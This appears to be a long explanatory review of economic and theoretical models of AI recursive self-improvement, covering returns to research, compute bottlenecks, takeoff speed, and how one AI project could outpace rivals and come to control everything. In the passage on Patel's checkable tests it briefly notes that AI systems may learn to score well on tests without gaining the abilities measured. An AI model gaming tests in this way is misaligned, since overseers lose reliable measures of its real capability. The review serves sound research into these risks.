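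All these estimates come from a period when people did the research and had more compute every year. The model applies them to AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters with a second estimate, which uses OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, compute about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold, which are continuously compounded rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. They estimated that compute made up two-thirds of research spending, and gave it the same share of the weight in research input. Total input therefore grew at a rate of about 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

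They then assumed that labour and compute combine in a standard way, known as a Cobb–Douglas function, in which research input is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3) and K is compute for experiments. If K is fixed and L doubles, input rises by only 26%. This replaces λ with λ/3 in the growth exponent, so the value to compare with 1 is a third of r. The same data can therefore put r on either side of the threshold:

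| Reading of the OpenAI data | Value to compare with 1 |
|---|---|
| Staff get credit for all the progress | 1.3 |
| Staff and compute share the credit, and both grow with A | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute share the credit, and compute is fixed | 0.32 |

The third reading best matches the scenario of AI researchers on fixed hardware. Dividing the estimates from paper counts by three gives about 0.4 to 0.6, so these are all below 1 too.

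Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection and halved their range because of it. They also replied that with better software, experiments and training runs need less compute, so researchers can do more of them on the same hardware. That helps only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. They added that hardware probably won't stay fixed.

A threefold cut would lower their range of 1 to 4 to about 0.3 to 1.3, which still includes the threshold. So the disagreement is about both compute and how much to raise r for the new capabilities that efficiency measures leave out, which nobody has a good way to measure.

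Growing compute may also distort the measurement of software progress. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement in AI that extra compute doesn't explain, but some software improvements, such as the transformer, work well only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability is training compute (T) multiplied by either algorithm quality (A) or T, whichever is smaller. While compute grows, better algorithms keep raising capability. If T stops at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Historical data from such a world could give a high r, even though growth would stall once compute was fixed.

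Moving from human to AI researchers could also change λ. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to waste less effort, since copies can share what they know. On the other hand, there might suddenly be many more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.8, the model would predict progress 250 times as fast, or a year's worth in a day and a half. Some experiments take longer than that, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists have mostly tested the model on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well it works at such speeds.

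Because of these problems, Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical work on past data will help much. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each one improves the software.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that could apply earlier, while people still do some of it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gaining one point on it takes about 15% more software efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they estimate r at about 1, which means that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without extra people or compute only if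 each one-point gain in capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when most evidence suggested that AI brought little benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

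That conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The next table applies the same method to several of these estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
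| 3-fold (initial training) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% a point would already be enough.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the benefit per point had started at zero and risen steadily, the latest point would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026).

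The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates gains in AI capability from gains in efficiency, which the basic model combines. Tadepalli objects that if only the quantity of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many tasks that must all be done. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of them, while greater efficiency lets the same compute do more work on the tasks it can already do.

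Efficiency and capability cannot replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, AI spreads the same amount of work over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and growth runs away only if both are above 1. The lower return replaces r in p = 1 + β(r − 1).

Human-only tasks never disappear in this model, but their share can shrink fast enough for growth to run away. With the figure Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can make up for another, each halving of that share raises the maximum possible research output about sixfold.

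He estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons and efficiency growth from earlier studies. His estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values for all the uncertain quantities at random, growth ran away in 49% of cases. It ran away in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing everything else in the model.

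The compute in Tadepalli's model only runs AI researchers. He leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would slow them down, so the 49% is an incomplete forecast and, on that count, probably too high.

Software returns below 1 wouldn't rule out runaway growth in the wider economy. The model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Ord cites, adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research can speed up others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.8 and economic loops of 0.3 would together pass the threshold of 1. The economic loops would be slower, though, since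 some depend on building more hardware.

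## What could stop or slow the growth?

High returns to research aren't enough to keep growth accelerating. For instance, a new version of an AI system may have to wait for a slow test, or its designers may run short of compute. Such an obstacle may prevent runaway growth or only delay it. It may also leave early growth unaffected but limit how capable the system can eventually become.

### Steps that can't be hurried

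Suppose a round of AI research takes 100 days, and ten of them go to work that better AI can't speed up, such as a trial with human users. If AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the round takes 10.9 days, making research about 9.2 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the trial would still last ten days, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

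| Share of the round that keeps its old speed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, shrinking the part of research that it can't speed up helps much more than speeding up the rest. If that part is 10% of the work, speeding up the rest 1,000 times instead of 100 times adds only 8% to the pace of research. Keeping the speedup at 100 times but cutting the slow part to 1% makes research more than five times as fast.

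A step that takes a fixed amount of time also sets a minimum generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that this rules out a singularity, but rapid exponential growth is still possible.

The slow share might shrink, though. In Tadepalli's model, the slow steps are tasks that only people can do. Suppose these make up a tenth of research. If research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, the limit is again tenfold. But if more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. He also estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time its time horizon doubles, so the limit keeps rising.

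That estimate comes from 96 tasks in METR's tests and assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. It also doesn't apply to time spent waiting. A more capable AI could take over running a ten-day trial, but the trial would still take ten days.

A slow part can limit the result of research as well as its pace. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that depends on two processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A follows from

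1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each use half the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 100 times as efficient makes the whole system 1.98 times as efficient, and improving it further can never bring the total gain above two. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Progress is fast until the other process uses nearly all the compute, and then it stalls unless AI starts to improve that process too. Some parts of the system also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

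AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run on less compute. New model designs are harder to check because testing one requires training a model. A spurt of progress from the easier work is therefore limited, but only until AI can do the harder research.

### Too little compute for experiments

Much of AI research consists of training models to see what happens. If AI supplied a company with a million researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have nothing to run their experiments on. How much this would slow progress depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

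Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough compute for ten experiments a month. If every discovery takes one experiment and a month of one researcher's time, researchers and compute are perfect complements, and a thousand researchers would still make only ten discoveries a month. If a researcher can instead make a discovery by thinking for a month without an experiment, the two are substitutes, and extra researchers keep adding discoveries.

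Economists describe the cases in between with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero for perfect complements, and the two inputs count as complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The next table shows how research output changes when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and compute stays fixed. It uses a standard formula that gives researchers and compute equal weight.

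| σ | Gain from 1,000 times as many researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | no limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | no limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for self-improvement on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, growth runs away whenever r is above 1, as in the basic model of research. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour accounts for only part of progress. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to what any number of AI researchers can achieve. Growth could then run away only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. But in that case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

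They estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If it more than doubles compute per researcher when the relative price halves, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which corresponds to a sixfold increase for each halving, so compute and researchers looked like strong substitutes.

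But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models. Computing was getting cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. The new estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

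The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. If the first analysis were right, the size of the largest models should have made no difference. It made a large difference, which favours the second analysis, but that analysis relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but could badly distort the result if it changed. Even the 2024 figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

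The first result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the new estimate qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of the threshold of 1, and too close to it to show which side is right.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be a randomised experiment of the kind Ho and Whitfill proposed, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could run it with AI instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

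AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test needs. Whitfill and Wu allow for this but point out that a fixed advantage, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the condition for runaway growth. It gives a single boost, after which compute is scarce again. To escape the shortage, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

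If experiments and researchers are complements, scarce compute prevents runaway growth on fixed hardware. Software efficiency would still rise without a ceiling, but at a falling percentage rate. More chips would ease the shortage, so it may only delay runaway growth if the world keeps building data centres. The length of the delay depends partly on politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

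### Do mathematics and physics set a limit?

Some critics have argued that self-improvement is impossible in principle, or nearly so. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a programmer's mailing-list post about recursive self-improvement, lists arguments on both sides. One argument against is that a program can't write another program of greater algorithmic complexity. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

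That September Mahoney turned the idea into a model, which Yampolskiy describes. In it, a goal is a rule that scores every possible output, and one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. Each program in a self-improving series can write the next one. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

A self-improving program gains little information even over many generations, because the first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program. Anyone who has both can run the first program to get the second, run the second to get the third, and so on. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so describing the millionth program takes only about 20 bits more than describing the first, apart from a small fixed overhead. Yampolskiy concludes that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge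 in practice.

But a limit on a program's length doesn't limit its speed. Suppose one program takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a puzzle with n pieces, and another takes n² steps. Both might fit on a page. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a puzzle with 50 pieces takes the slow program 13 days and the fast one 2.5 millionths of a second. A program that replaced itself with the faster version would become much faster without becoming more complex. In many growth models, program power means this kind of efficiency, so Mahoney's result doesn't limit it.

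Complexity is also a poor measure of skill. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself plays far better after a trillion practice games than after one, but its shortest description is nearly the same, since only the number of games has to change.

Another argument on Mahoney's list was that an agent able to reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy presents a version of it as a proof by contradiction. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting is part of a solution, so the original could solve the problem after all. This argument leaves out time in the same way. If the rewriting takes a year and the new program then solves the problem in a second, the original did in a sense solve it in a year, but the next problem of that kind takes only a second.

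Mahoney soon accepted that his model didn't capture what he wanted. In *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008), another member of the mailing list, objected that a program that rewrites itself doesn't really differ from one that changes its data as it runs. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, any program whose output would score higher with more running time counted as self-improving. Denis later suggested defining improvement as using less time and memory.

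Yampolskiy's survey also covers limits that don't depend on program length. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, though he thinks current hardware is obviously far from that limit. Some tasks have a best possible answer. Computers have solved checkers, for example, so no amount of intelligence could produce a program that plays it better. No algorithm can solve certain other problems.

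Another large group of problems probably has no method that is both exact and fast in every case. Yampolskiy infers that better answers to these will have to come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. That goes too far, because the difficulty concerns the worst cases. Finding the shortest delivery route is one of these problems, yet clever programs find nearly perfect routes through thousands of stops. All these limits are real, but none is known to be close to human ability, so runaway growth could continue for a long time before reaching one.

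Other results in the survey concern a program's ability to check its own successor. According to Rice's theorem, no program can examine every possible program and decide correctly whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But a designer needs to judge only the programs it is considering, and it can choose ones that are easier to test. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true. A program that refused to build a successor without such a proof might therefore never build one, but a program that relied on tests, as human engineers do, still could.

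Tests miss some errors, however, and Yampolskiy worries that small ones could build up over many generations. Eventually the program might stop working or misjudge which of its successors were better. This could end the growth at any level, and no theory predicts when. The errors might also damage the system's goals without slowing it down.

### What can a program learn on its own?

After Denis's objection, Mahoney tried to define self-improvement more narrowly, as improvement without any outside information. Such a system would have to start with a goal and a way to test its own progress. Mahoney therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution.

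A lack of outside information limits what a program can learn. It can't work out how a coin landed if it didn't see the toss, and neither can any successor it builds. But it can learn a great deal from what it already has. The rules of chess determine who wins each game, so a program can improve by playing against itself. It could also work out consequences of the axioms of mathematics that nobody has found yet.

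AI research falls between these cases. A company's own code and data largely determine which of two training methods will work better, but usually somebody has to run both to find out. Those runs use compute to supply the missing information, so this limit is partly the shortage of experiments again. AI companies also don't have to isolate their systems, and their models can read new research and learn from users.

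Many AI researchers have long believed that a program can't improve itself indefinitely. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, explains that after decades of failed attempts, researchers called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known of these attempts were AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for interesting new concepts. Both did well at first but then made little further progress.

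Hall also gives a theoretical reason for such failures. Every learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others. A strong preference makes learning faster but narrower, and the learner may get stuck with ideas that are good only by its own standards. A learner without a strong preference takes too long to learn anything complicated.

Hall still thought unlimited self-improvement was possible. Evolution also searches for improvements, and it kept finding them after single-celled life, when it ought to have stalled. He found science an even more convincing example. A scientist may never escape the assumptions of their field, but other scientists have different assumptions, and the community keeps learning. If people could build one AI with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them. He expected growth to be slower than many people feared, because it would require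 many AI systems at the level of research scientists.

The comparison with science is persuasive about variety but less persuasive about isolation, because scientists learn from telescopes and laboratories as well as from colleagues. The record of failures is also weaker evidence than it was. Hall predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed, but programming was one of the first things AI learned to do well.

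Newer evidence comes from a study that the podcaster Patel did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, and described in a November 2026 discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Patel says that most of the gain from better data came from filtering existing text and generating synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning work that AI could take over. AI researchers would have had trouble producing the better data alone if it had come mainly from experts in other fields.

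Filtering can't help forever, because it only selects from text people have already written. Cunningham and colleagues think it probably gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, since AI systems could help design new practice problems. A lack of outside information therefore limits how far a sealed-off program can improve, but it is more likely to delay an AI company than to stop it.

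### The sceptics of 2026

Some recent critics accept that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubt that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. According to Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in its ability speeds up research less than the last, and that further progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

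Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who are less pessimistic. Their figures give 9% per point of capability, against the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. But the 9% relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16-point rise in capability, and the loop would have to be between three and seven times as strong. Naam's range is therefore plausible if the lower reports are closer to the truth.

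In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is the best evidence against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, although it covers only one company and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. It doesn't show that a loop of AI self-improvement could sustain itself, since Anthropic still had human researchers and a growing supply of compute.

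Believers in an intelligence explosion also expect companies to run huge numbers of AI agents doing research at once. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that this would make AI dramatically more capable. His arguments are mostly about how strong the self-improvement loop is now, so they suggest a delay. They would rule out runaway growth only if the loop stayed weak as AI improved. He admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

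In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Salvaggio (2026) questions whether AI is improving at the right things. He attributes much of its recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method in which a computer checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Tests of AI progress also tend to use questions with checkable answers, so better scores don't show that AI is getting better at other parts of research, such as choosing a good question or recognising that an approach has failed.

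Salvaggio describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. Apart from the engineering, the agents did very badly. They ignored feedback and kept going when an approach was clearly hopeless. He also thinks many copies of one model lack the variety that recursive improvement needs. This is a problem for Hall's imagined community of AI scientists, because copies with the same training may all get stuck on the same problems.

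Patel replied to similar objections a week after Salvaggio's article appeared. He argued that AI research does have checkable measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a new video game, and whether it could discover general relativity after reading only texts written before 1700. Improvements found on one task also tend to work on others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

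This is a good answer to the claim that computers can't mark AI research. It is less convincing about the agents that failed to change course, because a score can show that an idea has failed without suggesting a better one. Some of Patel's tests would also take a lot of compute, and AI systems may learn to score well without gaining the ability the tests are supposed to measure. Salvaggio's objection therefore describes a delay that could last until AI learns to choose its own research questions. The delay would be permanent only if training on checkable tasks never led to that ability.

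Cunningham and colleagues describe a possibility in between, in which AI rapidly gets better at making algorithms efficient while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. There could then be runaway growth in efficiency with much less effect on the rest of the economy. They add that the progress might not stay narrow, because a system optimizing only for its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which could quickly improve its other abilities too.

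## How fast would a takeoff be under these models?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters have no earlier takeoff to extrapolate from, and experts disagree widely even about when AI will match people. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on how that is defined.

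Simple models can show where such disagreements come from, but can't settle them. Between April and December 2025, for example, the group moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. This was due more to a change in how the model treated the help AI gives researchers before it can replace them than to new evidence. Anyone who doubts the later date can try other numbers in that part of the model, but only some of the numbers come from data and the rest are guesses.

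### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the simplest models in his 2014 book Superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it splits a forecast into two guesses, one about effort and one about difficulty.

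Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long a system takes to get from human level to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People would have time to set up new institutions during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they could rely only on what they had already prepared.

At first, nearly all the effort comes from outside researchers. As the system improves, it contributes more itself, and Bostrom calls the point where its own contribution becomes the larger one the crossover. To see what this does to the curve, let A be the system's contribution as a multiple of the outsiders' contribution, which stays constant. Total effort is then 1 + A. Suppose also that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/A, so that

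dA/dt = kA(1 + A)

If the outsiders worked alone, 1 + A would be replaced by 1 and A would grow exponentially. The next table assumes that A would double every year in that case, and that the system's contribution starts at a hundredth of the outsiders'.

| System's contribution, relative to outsiders | Outsiders do all the work | System helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 (crossover) | 6.6 years | 5.7 years |
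| 10 | 10.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 100 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |

For the first three years the two histories are almost the same, and they would be hard to tell apart by growth rate alone. After the crossover, the system takes about a year to become a hundred times as productive as the outsiders, and the equation reaches its singularity five days later. A takeoff lasting about a year would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

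Takeoff speed depends largely on how recalcitrance is assumed to change. Ben Hoffman solves the equation for several assumptions in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Once the system does nearly all the work, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p. If recalcitrance falls as in the table, p is 2 and growth reaches a singularity. If recalcitrance is constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, p is 0 and growth is linear.

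Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level. Researchers might be missing just one insight, a project could buy much more hardware, and a system that had learned to read could quickly absorb everything on the internet. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* objected that a project would probably have used up these easy gains before reaching human level. They were right about reading, since language models absorbed much of the internet while still far worse than people at most work. Bostrom also expected a system near human level to attract a lot of investment, and that has happened. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but couldn't exclude a slow one.

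To reach the crossover, the project has to contribute more to its own progress than everyone else does, including the people who make its chips and publish the research it uses, so more effort isn't enough. Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. In an example from the notes, Google improves its search engine by 10%. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes very slightly sooner.

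### Projects that trade

Bostrom's equation leaves out the possibility that a system gets smarter faster by earning money than by working on itself. Hoffman points out that this matters for the common prediction that a self-improving AI will leave its rivals behind and end up in control of everything. For that to happen, self-improvement must be the fastest route to greater intelligence, as well as a fast one. If earning money is faster, AI projects depend on the wider economy and tend to grow along with it.

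In his extension, a system's intelligence depends on its software, S, which it writes itself, and its hardware, H, which it buys:

A = S^α × H^β

The system divides its effort between writing better software and earning money for hardware. Hoffman shows that the best share for software is α/(α + β), whatever hardware costs. If the two exponents are equal, the system should spend half its effort earning money. This remains true if wages rise or hardware gets cheaper at a steady percentage rate.

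How the system grows depends on α + β. If the sum is 1, growth is exponential. If it is larger, growth reaches a singularity, and if it is smaller, growth fades. Suppose α and β are both 0.6. With fixed hardware, doubling the software makes the system only about 1.5 times as intelligent, so growth fades. But if the system can also buy hardware, the sum is 1.2 and growth reaches a singularity. A project that can't sustain an explosion on its own might therefore sustain one by trading for hardware.

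That kind of takeoff would be more public, because competitors could buy the same chips. Whether one project still got far ahead would depend mostly on secrecy. If leading projects share or license their algorithms, Hoffman expects that others could build an equally good system whenever doing so was profitable. In his model, a project can also buy any amount of hardware without affecting the price, which would be unrealistic for a project large enough to compete with the rest of the world.

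### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky classified the possible outcomes by what happens when a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. In an intelligence fizzle, the returns fall so quickly that each gain leads to very little further improvement. The argument for a fizzle is that research usually gets harder as a field advances, as it has for chips.

In an intelligence combustion, AI greatly speeds up growth, but the growth spreads through the economy. Hanson's position, as Yudkowsky presents it, comes closest to this. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements that firms would sell to each other and copy, so the whole world would speed up roughly together. Hoffman's model suggests that Hanson would be right when projects gain more from trade than from secret work on their own software.

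In an intelligence explosion, one system's improvements feed mainly into its own further improvement. Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that this progress would speed up. Natural selection turned ape brains into human brains, apparently without steeply diminishing returns, even though selection did not get better at design. An AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer each time. The evidence gives some indication of how far intelligence can rise above an ape's, but it comes from one lineage and a process that took millions of years. It can't show how fast returns diminish for engineers who start at human level.

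On the continuous-progress view, self-improvement begins so gradually that nobody could name the day it started, so neither a fizzle nor an explosion may have a clear starting date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" as an example of the case for slow takeoff. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be faster growth than the world has ever had.

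Suppose AI makes research 1% faster this year and this extra speed doubles annually. After five years research is 32% faster, which might be hard to attribute to AI rather than other causes. After eight years it is about 3.6 times as fast, and after ten years more than 11 times as fast. The same process drives the growth throughout, just as the equation stays the same when A passes 1 at the crossover in the table. A gradual start gives people more warning if they look for small effects, but it doesn't guarantee that the later stages will be slow.

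### Simulating a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives probabilities instead of these categories. Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation assumes that the company's compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal.

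Davidson and Houlden first estimated how much faster software would improve straight away. Having 30 times as many researchers, all thinking 30 times as fast, would not speed up progress 900-fold, because work would be duplicated and compute would be scarce. In a simple economic model, the extra researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers' survey answers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower estimate, with a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

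The second quantity is the returns to research, r, which determines whether progress then accelerates. They started with the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments, which resulted in a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This implies about a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

The third is the distance to the best possible software. They assumed that training the first AI researchers would take about 10²⁸ calculations, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. AI training could therefore become about four orders of magnitude (ten thousand times) more efficient before it matched human learning. But the brain is probably not the limit. It has about 10¹⁴ connections and takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in thirty years. By a rule of thumb for language models, a network of that size should learn from vastly more data,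 and a smaller, better-trained one could do as well with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. AI could also learn from better training material, and its parts can communicate faster than nerves do. Altogether, they allowed for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement.

That is much more than anyone has observed. The largest gain they found in Epoch's data was two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2. They call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

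In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limits. With the median values, it drops from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the distance, or slightly less than two of the eleven orders of magnitude. The acceleration would therefore be mild and fairly short. Progress would continue long afterwards, but at a falling rate.

Davidson and Houlden measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. The field went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. They assumed that half of this progress came from software and half from compute. If compute is fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

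They drew values at random from their ranges many times and counted how often progress passed certain marks. The middle column of the table shows the chances if software instead kept its initial speed and never came near a limit. Those chances follow directly from the range of 2 to 32.

| Amount of progress | Initial speed only | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth in one year | 60% | 57% |
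| 10 years' worth in one year | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years' worth in four months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years' worth in four months | 0% | 12% |

The one-year chances are nearly the same in both columns. In the simulation, feedback makes some explosions much faster, but low returns and approaching limits slow others, and over a year these effects roughly cancel. So the headline figures of about 60% and 20% depend mainly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Feedback matters more for short bursts, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months.

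Davidson and Houlden thought progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year, and might average more than ten times. They didn't expect it to reach thirty times that pace without a fundamentally new approach to AI. This puts them between people who expected no explosion and those, like Bostrom, who thought a takeoff within days was plausible.

They also tried two variations. In one, training runs had to get shorter as progress sped up, which made almost no difference. In the other, the help from AI started at 10% and grew over five years, as the continuous-progress view suggests. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rose to 32%. They gave this version a higher r and more room to grow because it begins earlier, when easier improvements remain, so the increase doesn't mean that a gradual start makes the explosion faster.

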